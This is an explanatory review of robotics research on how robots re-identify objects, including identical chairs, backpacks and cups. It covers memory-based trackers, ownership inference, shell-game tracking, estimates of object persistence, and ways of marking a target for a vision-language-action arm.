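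Another measure is how often a system recovers an object's correct label after the object has been out of view. REMIND did so for 85.5 per cent of reappearances, compared with 69.2 per cent for DAM4SAM and 45.7 per cent for MASA. But REMIND had the correct label in the first frame after only 58.2 per cent of reappearances, so a robot would make fewer mistakes if it waited a few frames before acting. These figures include every reappearance, even after a gap of a few frames, and every gap in this single short video is shorter than two and a half minutes.

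DAM4SAM ran out of graphics memory on 2.2 per cent of the ScanNet++ scenes with true outlines and on 66.9 per cent with the detector. The second figure is partly due to the team's adaptation, which started another memory for every detection that matched nothing. On the scenes DAM4SAM completed, REMIND scored higher in both settings, with 66.7 against 60.7 using true outlines and 61.3 against 58.0 using the detector.

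MASA was ahead of REMIND in only one setting, the full set of ScanNet++ scenes with the detector, and only slightly. REMIND leaves ambiguous detections without a confident label, and IDF1 counts these as misses. MASA labels more of the detections. Most ScanNet++ videos also stay in one room, where objects are rarely out of view for long, so REMIND's memory helps less.

REMIND was clearly the best of the three systems with few or a moderate number of same-category distractors in view, but its lead shrank as the number grew and finally disappeared. MASA's score fell from 62.1 in the least crowded scenes to 39.2 in the most crowded, but REMIND's fell faster. A robot looking for one of many similar dining chairs therefore could not count on the advantage shown in the table.

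REMIND can indicate when it is unsure of an object's identity, and a robot could then take another look or ask the owner. When REMIND narrowed an object down to several possible identities in the team's own video, the right one was among them 98.3 per cent of the time, and REMIND chose it 79.7 per cent of the time. On ScanNet++, the right identity was among the possibilities only 56.9 per cent of the time.

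### Which evidence mattered

The team removed one part of REMIND at a time, using true outlines.

| Version | Own video, IDF1 | ScanNet++, IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 90.35 | 62.47 |
| Detections matched one at a time | 90.54 | 61.30 |
| No neighbour evidence | 69.73 | 60.39 |
| No background evidence | 55.56 | 37.53 |

Joint assignment made no real difference on the team's own video and only a small one on ScanNet++. The reduced versions ran out of memory on about a fifth of the ScanNet++ scenes, so the figures in the last column don't all cover the same scenes. Still, the two-chair problem seems to have been rare once the other evidence had made the scores distinct.

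Background mattered most to REMIND's performance. Without it, REMIND scored less than two points above MASA on the team's own video, although it still had its object and part embeddings, both memories and the neighbours. Most of its advantage on that video therefore depends on recognising an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on reference photographs, in which both Michieli and colleagues and Shen and colleagues got better results by removing the background, but the stored views come from different places. An owner's reference photographs may show a mug in another room, so their background can be misleading. REMIND collects its views where it later looks for the object, and the objects in its tests don't move while the camera is away.

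### When somebody moves the object

If someone swaps the two identical chairs while the robot is out of the room, the bookcase chair now stands by the window, where it scores 0.86 against the window chair's record and 0.74 against its own. The other chair also scores 0.86 against the wrong record and 0.74 against its own. Joint assignment makes the error look more convincing, because the wrong pairing totals 1.72 and the right one totals 1.48.

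An agent can also confuse chairs that look different. With these weights and equal part scores, the whole-object similarity would have to be more than 0.24 higher for the right record to outweigh the background. Neighbouring objects can add to the error. If someone carries a backpack to another room, REMIND may rule out the right identity because the new neighbours are inconsistent with it.

REMIND is designed for static objects, but many personal belongings move every day. A memory for these has to allow an object's location to change while its identity stays the same.

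### A backpack that changes place but not owner

*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot that learns who owns which object by watching people in an office. The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, measures depth as well as colour and places each sighting on a map. COOL then groups the sightings into records, one for each person and one for each object.

While an object stays in view, a tracker links its sightings. After a gap, COOL compares the new embedding with all the stored sightings and takes the 12 most similar. It groups these by object and gives each object a score:

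score = 0.65 × average similarity + 0.35 × highest similarity

COOL's score for an object is a compromise between its mean and maximum similarity to several reference views. COOL accepts the best object only if its similarity is high enough and its score is at least 0.03 above the runner-up's. If backpack A had a mean of 0.80 and a maximum of 0.88, its score would be 0.828. Backpack B, with 0.79 and 0.86, would score 0.815. The gap is less than 0.03, so COOL would accept neither.

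COOL infers ownership from how people interact with objects. When the detector finds a person and an object close together, a vision-language model labels their interaction, such as drinking from a bottle or picking up a bag. COOL stores the person, object, action, place and time, but not an owner. When someone asks for "Simba's backpack", a language model uses the stored interactions to infer whether the backpack belongs to one person, is shared, or has no clear owner. Repeated use by one person counts for more than holding the object once or standing near it.

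Because of this separation, the robot can still identify a backpack's owner after the backpack moves. A new sighting in another room adds a location to the backpack's record and leaves the earlier interactions in place, so the robot still infers that the backpack is Simba's and drives to the latest location. This depends on correct re-identification. If COOL added the sighting to the record of somebody else's backpack, the robot would drive to Simba's backpack when looking for that person's.

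The team tested this with two similar backpacks that different people had used. After someone moved one, the robot had to go to a named person's backpack and stop within a metre of it. It succeeded in nine of ten runs, but with so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55 per cent. The researchers also loaded the memory with the observations each task required, so the result is better evidence about choosing an owner and a location than about re-identifying a backpack unaided.

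The published settings also block a match when the new sighting is more than two metres from the average position of the stored ones. Huber and colleagues do not explain how a backpack that moves farther than that keeps its record. COOL may create a new record and later merge it with the old one, since it regularly merges records of the same category whose average embeddings have a similarity above 0.643. But two similar backpacks could also pass that threshold, and merging their records would mix the histories of two owners.

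Huber and colleagues compared how well encoders grouped pictures of objects in their office. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the encoder they chose, reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. DINOv3 scored 0.72. CLIP scored 0.28 because it put nearly everything in the same group. However, most of the pictures showed chairs and couches, and only one showed a backpack.

A test on three hours of a television sitcom shows more clearly how much identity errors matter. COOL answered 84.3 per cent of 30 ownership questions correctly. When the researchers deleted 40 per cent of the sightings from its memory, accuracy was still 81.5 per cent. When they swapped half of the identities, it fell to 50.0 per cent. Breaking a fifth of the tracks into pieces and removing their names reduced accuracy to 63.7 per cent. The robot can evidently miss many events and still work out who owns an object, as long as it links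 the events it sees to the right person and object.

A correct record can become outdated, so COOL sends the robot back to rooms it has not visited recently or where people often move things. If someone moves the backpack, the robot will still go to the backpack's old place until it sees it in the new one.

### When two requests mean the same object

An agent can also lose track of an object's identity between requests. Someone might show it a photograph of a couch and an hour later ask for "the grey couch beside the bookcase". If both requests refer to the same couch, the agent can go straight back to it, but otherwise returning to the first couch is an error.

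Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STEGNav*, describe an agent that recognises a previously seen object in stages. As it explores a building, the agent builds a map that records each object's identity number, category, position, room, appearance embedding and picture. When the agent reaches a requested object and a vision-language model confirms it, the agent saves the object's number and appearance with the original request. It doesn't save the coordinates, but looks up the object's current position in the map.

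At the next request, STEGNav checks whether the saved number still exists and accepts the link if it does. If the number is gone, which can happen when the map merges two entries or recreates one, STEGNav uses CLIP to compare the saved appearance with objects in the current map. It accepts a match with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more if the rooms agree, and rejects one with 0.70 or less. In uncertain cases, a vision-language model receives the old and new requests, with any photographs, and judges whether they refer to the same physical object. The model is instructed not to rely on the shared category.

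A link to an earlier goal is only a suggestion, because the agent still compares the object with the new request. STEGNav also ignores some earlier successes. If the first request was for "a couch", any couch would have satisfied it, so reaching one is no evidence that it is the couch in a later photograph.

The weak point is the automatic acceptance at 0.92, because two identical chairs at one dining table could both reach that score and pass the room check. The room check also makes automatic acceptance less useful for belongings. A backpack carried from the bedroom to the hall would fail that check, so the vision-language model would probably have to identify it. Chen and colleagues report no test in which objects move.

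GOAT-Bench is a simulated benchmark in which an agent receives five to ten requests in a row in the same building. Each request names a category, describes an object or shows a photograph. STEGNav succeeded in 66.3 per cent of these requests, compared with 62.4 per cent for the best earlier system. On a smaller set of 278 requests, adding its memory of recent routes and earlier goals raised the success rate for requests with photographs from 68.2 to 73.9 per cent. Recognising repeated goals may not account for all of this gain, because a record of recent routes also saves the agent from searching the same places again.

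On the same set, confusion between objects of one category caused 13 failures with a simple map and 6 with the complete system. The researchers credit this drop mainly to another step, in which a vision-language model compares every candidate with the request. The counts are small, but they suggest that checking the candidate again helps even when the agent has a memory of it.

### Requests that name only an owner

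The phrase "Lily's backpack" identifies an object by its owner, not by its colour, shape or location, so an agent can act on it only if it has connected Lily to one particular backpack. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses such phrases in more than 2,000 trials across over 30 scanned homes.

PersONAL gives the agent a written summary of who owns what, whereas COOL has to infer ownership. In one summary, Annabelle owns the white kitchen cabinet to the right of the refrigerator, under a painting of a cow, and a glass display cabinet full of plants. The agent then receives a request for somebody's object. In the navigation version, it has 500 steps to find the object in a home it has never seen, and it must stop within a metre of the object.

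The other version tests stored identity more strictly. The agent first explores the home for up to 2,500 steps and builds a map. It receives the summary and the request only after exploring, and must then give the object's position on the map. While exploring, it can't know that the painting above one cabinet will matter. If its map has combined the two cabinets into one entry, it can't answer correctly. If it has stored one cabinet twice after seeing it from two sides, it may have to choose between two entries for the same cabinet.

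The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, each person owns one object and each object has one owner. At the medium level, a person can own several objects, so the agent needs both the owner's name and the object's category. At the hard level, people can also share objects. In one example, Brycen and Roman own the same fireplace, so "Roman's fireplace" and "Brycen's fireplace" should lead the agent to the same place. An agent that keeps a separate record for each phrase would wrongly treat them as two fireplaces.

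Ziliotto and colleagues report that current systems remain well below human performance. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, because a language model wrote its summaries. The researchers checked 300 trials by hand and found that a little over 90 per cent were correct.

PersONAL takes its objects from GOAT-Bench, but Ziliotto and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the original descriptions were wrong or too vague to be useful, so they rewrote or discarded them. STEGNav used the original benchmark, and on the smaller set it succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time with descriptions and 73.9 per cent with photographs. Part of that difference may reflect bad descriptions rather than a weakness in matching words to objects.

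The homes in PersONAL are static scans, and many of the objects, such as fireplaces and kitchen cabinets, would hardly move in real life. The summaries can therefore identify an object by its location. If a summary describes Lily's backpack as "under the table" and someone later hangs it in the hall, it is still Lily's backpack, but the description no longer fits. To find it, the agent must have replaced the description with a record of the backpack itself before it was moved, and must recognise it in the hall.

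## Can place and history tell identical objects apart?

Suppose Lily's backpack hangs in the hall beside another of the same model and colour. A robot can identify hers only by the bags' places and histories. If the robot saw Lily hang hers on the left hook, and neither bag has moved since, the left bag is hers. To use this fact, the robot needs a record for each bag and must keep each record linked to the correct bag.

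### Linking a name to a physical object

*Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) gave the first general definition of anchoring, which links symbols in a robot's planning software, such as "cup-22", to measurements from its camera, such as a green region in one part of the picture. Anchoring has three functions: "find" links a symbol to measurements of the right object, "track" keeps the link while the robot watches the object, and "reacquire" restores it when the object comes back into view.

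In *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, Coradeschi and Loutfi say that the stored link, or anchor, contains the symbol, the latest measurements, and a "signature", the robot's best estimate of properties such as colour, size and position. The robot can update the signature any number of times without changing which object the anchor refers to.

In their example, a robot patrolling a corridor finds two green garbage cans that look alike. They stand in different places, so the robot gives each its own anchor. It then drives up to them and uses an electronic nose, which detects ethanol in one. The robot stores the smell in that can's anchor and keeps it there when new camera images replace the old ones. The cans' positions let the robot keep the two anchors separate until it can smell a difference that its camera can't detect.

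The robot also has to decide when to delete an anchor. Each time it fails to see an object where it expects one, it lowers the anchor's "life" value, and it deletes the anchor when that value runs out. Deleting too soon loses the history of a bag that returns after a day, but if the robot waits too long, it may assign that history to another bag. When two anchors fit a request equally well, the robot may need to gather more information before it acts. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues had a mobile robot plan how to recover from such failures.

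### Why an unbroken path is enough

Solid objects move along continuous paths, and two of them can't be in the same place at once. A camera that takes pictures often enough can therefore follow a cup that has no distinguishing mark.

Suppose several identical cups stand at least 20 centimetres apart, and none moves more than 9 centimetres before the next picture. The owner's cup is then within 9 centimetres of its old position. Every other cup started at least 20 centimetres from that position, so it is still at least 11 centimetres away. The cup nearest to the old position must be the owner's. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* gives the general condition that tracking works when each object moves less than half the smallest gap between objects. As long as this condition holds, the program can identify the cup in every new picture without using its appearance.

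A robot can use an object's path to identify it only if the robot already knew which object it was at some earlier moment, such as when the owner put her cup down. If the robot loses track of the cup, later pictures of identical cups can't show whether it has resumed tracking the right one.

### How OCC4M stores places and paths

The robot memory in *OCC4M* keeps a separate entry for each object and uses positions and paths to tell identical objects apart. SAM 3 first finds everything that matches a short phrase such as "red cube". A single camera image shows the direction of each cube but not its distance, so the program extends a line from the camera through the cube to the known height of the table. This gives the cube's position in world coordinates, which are fixed to the room. When the robot drives to another spot, a stationary cube moves in the picture but keeps the same stored position.

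The memory predicts each object's next position by assuming that the object keeps its current velocity. A cube seen at 10 centimetres along the table and then at 16 should next appear at 22. The program matches all detections of one class to the stored entries by joint assignment, and a detection can match an entry only if it is within 12 centimetres of the predicted position. An unmatched detection starts a new entry, while an unmatched entry stays in memory with its last observed position so that the robot doesn't forget a cube when it looks away.

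When a cube vanishes within 11 centimetres of a cover, its position in memory is the cover's position until it reappears. A language model chooses a target by reading the memory entries as text, including the order in which objects appeared and moved.

### Shuffled covers and cubes that turn blue

The OCC4M team ran 50 simulated trials of each task. They compared the system with FrameSamp, which gives a vision-language model the whole recorded history and prompts it to point to the target. The same software moved the arm in both cases.

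In one task, three identical covers change places, and the robot has to pick up the one hiding a red cube. In another, red and green cubes all turn blue, and the robot has to sort them by their original colours.

| Task | OCC4M, right choice, % | OCC4M, task completed, % | FrameSamp, right choice, % | FrameSamp, task completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled covers | 88 | 90 | 74 | 74 |
| Recoloured cubes | 100 | 62 | 0 | 0 |

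OCC4M completed the cover task slightly more often than it made the right choice, because a choice counts as right only if it lies within 5 centimetres of the true position, while completing the task only requires the robot to grasp the right cover.

FrameSamp found the red cube in 54 per cent of trials with at most 16 frames and in 74 per cent with the complete history. Guessing would find it in a third of trials, so FrameSamp clearly used information from the video, and the improvement with the complete history suggests that frames from the middle of the shuffle helped. When the team replaced OCC4M's memory with exact information from the simulator, it chose correctly in all 50 trials. OCC4M's six errors therefore probably came from detection or tracking rather than from the language model that read the memory.

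The cubes stay where they are when they turn blue. *OCC4M* therefore only has to store which colour was at each position, and the result doesn't show that it could recognise a cube that had changed colour while out of view. FrameSamp's score of zero overstates its difficulty with identity, because it often failed to list a target for every cube. OCC4M's 19 failures on this task all came after it had made the right choices. The arm sorted about 90 per cent of individual cubes correctly, and at that rate it would get four right in a row about 66 per cent of the time.

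The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the stored tracks, because FrameSamp used a newer language model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) than OCC4M (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the models received different kinds of input. The team did not test a version of FrameSamp that also received stored positions.

### Remembering a place and following an object

A test with a real robot arm separately measured two abilities that can both be called "memory". In each of 20 trials, the camera recorded a white mug on a table before someone removed it. Someone then covered coloured cubes with three cups and shuffled the cups. The robot had to find the cup covering the red cube, and then the cup standing where the white mug had been. The results table gives the number of correct choices out of 20.

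| Method | Cup covering the red cube | Cup at the mug's old place |
|---|---|---|
| OCC4M | 17 | 19 |
| FrameSamp, 16 frames | 6 | 19 |
| FrameSamp, 32 frames | 5 | 20 |
| FrameSamp, all frames | 5 | 18 |

The mug's old place doesn't move, so one early frame is enough to find it. The red cube moves with its cup, so an early frame shows only where it began. FrameSamp identified the mug's old place almost perfectly but tracked the cube no better than chance, even with every frame. OCC4M could do both. These results cover only the choice of cup. When the arm carried out OCC4M's choices, it completed both requests in 9 of the 20 trials.

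The camera in that test was fixed, so a position in the picture worked as well as one in the room. In a simulated test, the robot moved 30 centimetres after a green cube vanished, and each method then had to find the cube's old location in the new view. *OCC4M* reports that its memory was right in all 50 trials, while FrameSamp was right in three. FrameSamp's median error was 28.8 centimetres, nearly the distance the robot had moved, so it had probably pointed to the cube's old spot in the picture. FrameSamp was right every time when the camera stayed still.

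### How two identities get swapped

Motion prediction helps a tracker follow two identical cups past each other, but it can also make the tracker mistake each cup for the other. In this invented example, cups A and B slide toward each other along nearly the same line. The numbers are positions in centimetres.

| Moment | Cup A | Cup B |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Frame 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Predicted for frame 3 | 20 | 10 |
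| Frame 3, if the cups pass each other | 20 | 10 |
| Frame 3, if both cups stop | 10 | 20 |

In both versions of frame 3, the detector reports one cup at 10 centimetres and another at 20. The tracker matches these positions to its predictions and records that the cups have passed each other. If the cups actually stopped, the tracker has swapped their identities. The 12-centimetre limit doesn't prevent this, because the wrong match fits the predictions exactly.

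More frequent pictures would help tell the cups apart. If each cup moved only 2 centimetres between frames and then stopped, one at 10 centimetres and the other at 20, the predicted positions would be 12 and 18. Matching each cup to its own prediction would give an error of 2 centimetres per cup, while swapping them would give an error of 8.

A missed detection can have the same effect. Suppose cup A stands at 0 cm and cup B at 15 cm. A hand picks up A, hiding it from the camera, while someone slides B to 5 cm. The only visible cup is now 5 cm from A's stored position and 10 cm from B's, so the tracker labels it A. If the hand then puts A down at 16 cm, the tracker labels that cup B. Keeping an unmatched entry is useful when a cup reappears near its old place, but here it lets the tracker match the entry to the wrong cup.

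Such errors build up when the cups keep crossing. If the tracker swaps two cups with probability *e* at each crossing, and its errors are independent, the chance that both names are right after *n* crossings is

(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2

With an error rate of 5 per cent per crossing, the chance that the names are correct falls to 67 per cent after ten crossings. It approaches 50 per cent as the crossings continue, because a second swap undoes the first and an even number of swaps becomes about as likely as an odd number.

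### Policies that learn to remember a shuffle

A policy, the network that chooses a robot's actions, can also learn from examples which parts of the past it needs. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining*, gave a vision-language-action model a few important earlier images along with the current one. They tested it with three identical red cubes in a row. A second arm swaps two of the cubes, using a temporary spot to hold one of them during the swap. The robot must then lift the cube that was originally in the middle.

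A small network selects three images: the starting row, the moment when one cube reaches the temporary spot, and the moment when the second arm grasps the other cube. These show which cubes change places. Every shuffle follows the same sequence, so the policy can infer the final arrangement without tracking the cubes between these images. A shuffle with more swaps would probably need more images and new training.

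In simulation, this policy succeeded in 100 per cent of trials. The same base model succeeded in 28 per cent with no earlier images and in 84 per cent with three images taken 40 steps apart. With images 30 or 50 steps apart, it succeeded in only 44 or 52 per cent, so an evenly spaced sample works only if it happens to include the right moments. Chen and colleagues report only percentages for the simulated trials.

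In 20 trials on a real arm, where a person swapped the cubes, the policy succeeded 11 times, the base model 3 times and another standard policy twice. Success also required a good grasp, so the policy may have chosen the right cube in more than 11 trials. Twenty trials are too few to measure its success rate precisely, since 11 successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent.

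*Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a compressed summary of the whole history with past images that a network retrieves because they seem relevant to the instruction. Its shell game used a longer, harder shuffle, in which the robot had to choose the right cup after three swaps. Each method had 30 trials on a real robot.

| Method | Successes out of 30 |
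|---|---|
| No memory | 9 |
| NativeMEM, which compresses the history | 11 |
| Dual-stream memory | 12 |
| FrameSamp+Modul, which samples past images at regular intervals | 16 |

Dual-stream memory had only three more successes than the policy with no memory. Its retrieval network had been trained to find the relevant images, using labels that marked the start, path and end of each swap. Finding those images evidently doesn't ensure that the policy can follow one cup through all of them. FrameSamp+Modul did better, but a difference of four successes could be due to chance.

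The same memory helped a lot when the robot had to count its own actions. With it, the robot picked up an object three times as instructed in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 8 for FrameSamp+Modul. This result raised the system's average over four tasks well above those of the other methods, although the memory helped little in the shell game.

Results are more mixed in simulated tasks with hidden objects. In a task where the covers stay put, dual-stream memory raised the success rate from 20.4 per cent, for the policy without memory, to 35.0 per cent. Memory helped much less when the covers changed places, raising success from 18.7 to 23.0 per cent. But in a second pair of tasks, which involve a button, it helped more when the covers moved. Success rose from 6.7 to 25.0 per cent with moving covers and from 22.2 to 28.0 per cent with stationary ones. All these rates are low, and Wang and colleagues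 regard persistent identity tracking as unsolved. They suggest adding an explicit way to carry each object's identity from one image to the next.

### When nobody watched the object

If the robot is out of the room, it cannot follow an object's path, so it can only estimate how likely each object is to have stayed in place. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) describes HiPer, a system that learns this probability for each object.

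For a new object, HiPer finds 30 training objects with a similar appearance and size and checks how long they tended to stay in one place. This gives a first estimate, which HiPer adjusts as it observes the object itself. It stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, and estimates the chance that the object will stay for one more day as

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With the published settings, a backpack whose first estimate is 90 per cent starts with *a* = 28.8 and *b* = 3.2. Each day that the robot confirms the bag is still there adds about 1 to *a*, so ten such days raise the estimate to 38.8 / 42, or 92 per cent. Each move adds about 1 to *b*, so three moves from the starting values would lower the estimate to 28.8 / 35, or 82 per cent. When HiPer recognises the bag in a new place, it keeps these numbers because they describe the bag rather than its location.

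If the robot looks at the hook and sees no bag, HiPer allows for the possibility that the detector missed it. It assumes that the detector misses a visible object 20 per cent of the time. If the bag had a 90 per cent chance of being there, one failed look lowers this to 64 per cent, and a second failed look straight afterwards lowers it to 27 per cent. HiPer removes an object from the map when the probability falls below 50 per cent. If the hook is out of view, not seeing the bag doesn't count as evidence.

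Canh and colleagues tested these predictions on 120 simulated sequences, each with eight visits spaced half a day to seven days apart. When they compared an object that stayed with one that left, HiPer gave the object that stayed a higher probability of staying about 91 per cent of the time. An older filter that assumes one rate of movement for all objects did so 79 per cent of the time. HiPer also predicted better than the older filter in 47 scanned real environments, but worse in five rooms where people rearranged things between nearly every visit.

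Most of the benefit came from the histories of similar objects. In the simulation, resetting an object's numbers whenever it moved made the predictions only slightly worse, and in the scanned environments it made no measurable difference. HiPer received correct outlines and tracks within each visit, so the tests don't include the tracking errors that a real robot would make.

Predicting that an object has moved is also easier than recognising it afterwards. HiPer correctly re-identified 61 per cent of the objects that had moved in the simulation and 67 per cent in the scanned environments. In the simulation, it wrongly matched 93 per cent of newly introduced objects to an object already in memory. One reason is that the simulator uses the same computer model for every object of a type, so a new mug looks exactly like one that has disappeared.

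### Two backpacks in the same two places

HiPer matches objects by appearance and position. It also estimates how often objects move but does not use those estimates for matching, although they can help determine whether two identical objects have swapped places.

Suppose Lily's backpack hangs on the left hook and an identical one hangs on the right. The robot leaves, and when it returns, there is again one bag on each hook. Each bag stays with probability *s* and moves independently of the other. A bag that moves lands on the other's hook with probability 0.2. If these are the only two bags, there are two explanations for what the robot sees:

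neither bag moved: *s*²

they swapped: (1 − *s*)² × 0.2²

The chance that they did not swap is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

*s*² / (*s*² + 0.04(1 − *s*)²)

If each bag stays with probability 0.9, the probability that the two were not swapped is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.0004), or 99.95 per cent. If each stays with probability 0.3, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0196), or 82 per cent. This is still fairly high because a swap requires both bags to move and each to land on the other's hook. But in the second case, a robot that assumed no swap would choose the wrong bag nearly one time in five.

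These two values of *s* could describe the same bags after the robot has been away for different lengths of time. If each bag has a 90 per cent chance of staying in place each day, its chance of staying there for eleven days is about 31 per cent. A robot should therefore become less certain the longer it is away, even if it finds the same scene when it returns.

An empty hook makes the identification less certain. Suppose there is one bag on the left hook and none on the right. Either Lily's bag stayed and the other went elsewhere, or Lily's went elsewhere and the other moved to the left hook. The second explanation is more likely than a full swap because only one bag has to land on a particular hook. The chance that the remaining bag is Lily's is 98 per cent if *s* is 0.9, and 68 per cent if *s* is 0.3.

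The assumption that the bags move independently may be unrealistic. Someone who takes down both bags to clean the hall could easily put them back the wrong way round. If this happens during 1 per cent of the robot's absences, and the bags otherwise move independently with *s* at 0.9, the chance that they swapped rises about 26-fold, from 0.05 to 1.3 per cent, although the robot sees the same two bags on the same two hooks.

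## How does a robot arm act on the right object once it is identified?

After a robot identifies the left backpack as Lily's, it still needs a way to direct its arm to that backpack. A standard vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate input for specifying a particular object. A designer can mark the object in the images, which leaves the VLA unchanged, or add an input for the object and train the VLA to use it.

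### Tinting the target red

Lee and colleagues mark the images, using a method called Visual Attentive Prompting (VAP). When the owner says "bring my cup", a program takes these steps:

1. It finds the phrase "my cup" in the instruction and extracts the category, "cup".
2. The detector Grounding DINO draws a box around every cup in each camera's image.
3. DINOv2 computes an embedding for each box, and five reference images of the owner's cup vote for the box they most resemble.
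4. A segmentation network outlines the cup in the winning box, and SAM 2 follows that outline through later frames.
5. The program lays a half-transparent red tint over the outlined cup in every frame.
6. It changes the instruction to "bring the red cup".

The VLA then acts on the tinted images and the new instruction. Its robot training has usually taught it to respond to colour words, so it can act on "the red cup" even though it has never learned what "my cup" refers to. Choosing the cup takes about a quarter of a second at the start of a task. Tracking the cup adds 0.02 seconds to each step, on top of the 0.20 seconds the VLA takes to compute its actions.

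The tint and the new wording work only when used together. The table shows success rates on two simulated robots when Lee and colleagues removed one or the other.

| Input to the VLA | Google Robot, % | WidowX, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tint and new wording | 62.7 | 83.5 |
| Tint only | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| New wording only | 15.8 | 18.8 |

The same VLA averaged about 22 per cent on the WidowX tasks with neither change, so adding only the tint made it worse. The red tint may make the cup look unfamiliar when nothing in the instruction refers to it. If only the wording changes, the instruction refers to a red cup that may not be there.

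Users can refer to an object without saying "my cup". When a small language model replaced the search for the word "my", it identified the intended object from requests such as "the one I used earlier" in at least 94 per cent of cases. Success rates changed by less than four points.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Every test scene contained the target and two distractors of the same category, so a random choice would be right a third of the time. Lee and colleagues compared VAP with the same VLA given one of three other inputs: the owner's words unchanged, a description of the object that GPT-5.1 wrote from the reference images, or a learned token. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the 11 simulated tasks. For the description condition, it shows the better result from a short and a long description.

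| Task | Owner's words | Description | Learned token | VAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the pen holder | 8.5 | 9.1 | 24.0 | 60.3 |
| Move the bottle | 48.6 | 58.8 | 51.7 | 75.0 |
| Pick up the shaver | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 71.3 |
| Put down the owl figurine | 30.3 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 95.0 |
| Touch the leather bag | 33.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 89.2 |
| Touch the miniature house | 29.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 52.4 |
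| Touch the cat figurine | 35.2 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 51.6 |

VAP did best on all 11 tasks, but its lead varied widely. The touching tasks require no grasp, so they come closest to measuring the choice of object alone. On these tasks, the VLA given the owner's words scored about the same as random choice. VAP scored 89.2 per cent on the bag but only 51 to 61 per cent on the other four objects.

A description can also be enough when it singles out the target. In a version of the bottle task with altered scenes, the arm moved the right bottle in 71.5 per cent of trials with a short description and in 72.4 per cent with VAP.

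The physical trials used a small arm with three cameras. They covered eight belongings, including a cup, a slipper and a pouch, with 20 trials for each. In the four tasks where the arm only had to select the object, VAP succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, text descriptions in 40 to 45 per cent and the unaided policy in 30 per cent. In the four tasks where it had to pick the object up and put it somewhere, VAP raised success from 18.8 to 58.8 per cent.

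The reference images for these trials came from the robot's own cameras, so they had the same lens and colour settings, and probably the same lighting, as the images in which the robot had to find the object. The trials show that VAP can tell three slippers apart under these conditions, but they don't test whether it would recognise a slipper from a phone photo taken in another room.

More reference images improved success, but the gains shrank as images were added. On the simulated WidowX, the success rate was 61.9 per cent with one image, 78.4 with three, 83.5 with five and 85.2 with seven.

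VAP can also mark two belongings at once. For "put my pouch near my vase", it tinted one red and the other blue and reworded the request to match. Across five such requests on the real arm, success ranged from 60 to 75 per cent. In a separate test, the arm had to put two belongings into a bowl one after the other. It completed both steps in 13 of 20 trials and moved a distractor in 4.

### Why a recognised name did not guide the arm

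The learned token is the most puzzling of the alternatives, because it seemed to represent the object well but usually failed to direct the arm to it. Lee and colleagues trained it in PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside their VLA, using questions about whether the object was in a picture, much as Yo'LLaVA trains its tokens. The pictures included the same distractors that would appear in the test, and the model answered more than 95 per cent of the questions correctly. But with the token copied into the VLA, the arm moved the right pen holder in only 33.1 per cent of trials and completed the task in 24.0 per cent.

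The gap comes mostly from how often the arm went for the right pen holder, not from how well it grasped. In trials where it moved the right one, it completed the task about 73 per cent of the time with the token and 68 per cent with VAP.

Lee and colleagues attribute this failure to drifting attention. They mapped which parts of the image the token drew information from as the arm moved. In some trials, the strongest response began on the target and shifted to a similar object when the view changed. In others, it stayed on the target and the arm still failed. They show individual trials and don't count how often drift came before an error, so the maps can't establish how much of the failure drift causes.

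The results with the tint alone suggest that drift is not the whole explanation. The tint stays on the right object in every frame, yet the VLA succeeded in only 5 to 7 per cent of trials when the instruction still said "my cup". Even with a steady signal, the VLA needed words it had learned to connect with actions. The learned token may fail partly for the same reason, since it never occurred in the VLA's robot training. The comparison is imperfect because the tint, unlike the token, changes how the object looks.

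The recognition test was also easier than the robot's task. A model can answer whether the pen holder is in a picture without indicating where it is, while the arm has to locate it among three. The test was also run on PaliGemma before robot training turned that model into a VLA. Lee and colleagues checked that this training hardly changed the table of word embeddings, but it may have changed how the many later layers process a word. Repeating the test on the VLA's own vision-language layers during a trial would show whether the model can still recognize the object after robot training.

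There is independent evidence that VLAs can respond poorly to unfamiliar requests. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for π0.5, one of the two VLAs used with VAP, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Pro. π0.5 succeeded in 17 to 38 per cent of trials when objects swapped starting positions, but in at most 1 per cent when the task changed. A policy with this weakness may well also have trouble with a new word.

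### Masks, points and hidden objects

A designer could mark the target more simply, for example with a point. Lee and colleagues compared several marks on the simulated WidowX, using the same VLA for each.

| Mark | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Tinted mask | 83.5 |
| Tinted box | 47.2 |
| Circle | 40.5 |
| Numbered marker | 36.8 |
| Point | 32.0 |
| Arrow showing a path | 28.5 |

They argue that points and arrows show where to act at one moment, while a mask keeps the same object marked throughout the task. The wording may also contribute, because "the red mug" fits a mug tinted red but not a white mug with a red point on it. A box also tints the table and perhaps part of the next mug. The comparison therefore shows which mark suits a VLA with no training in using marks, and a policy trained with points might do much better.

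Success on the WidowX also depended on the tint's opacity. It was 26.0 per cent at 10 per cent opacity and 65.8 per cent at full opacity. A fully opaque tint hides details that help with grasping. Doubling the mask's size reduced success to 60.8 per cent.

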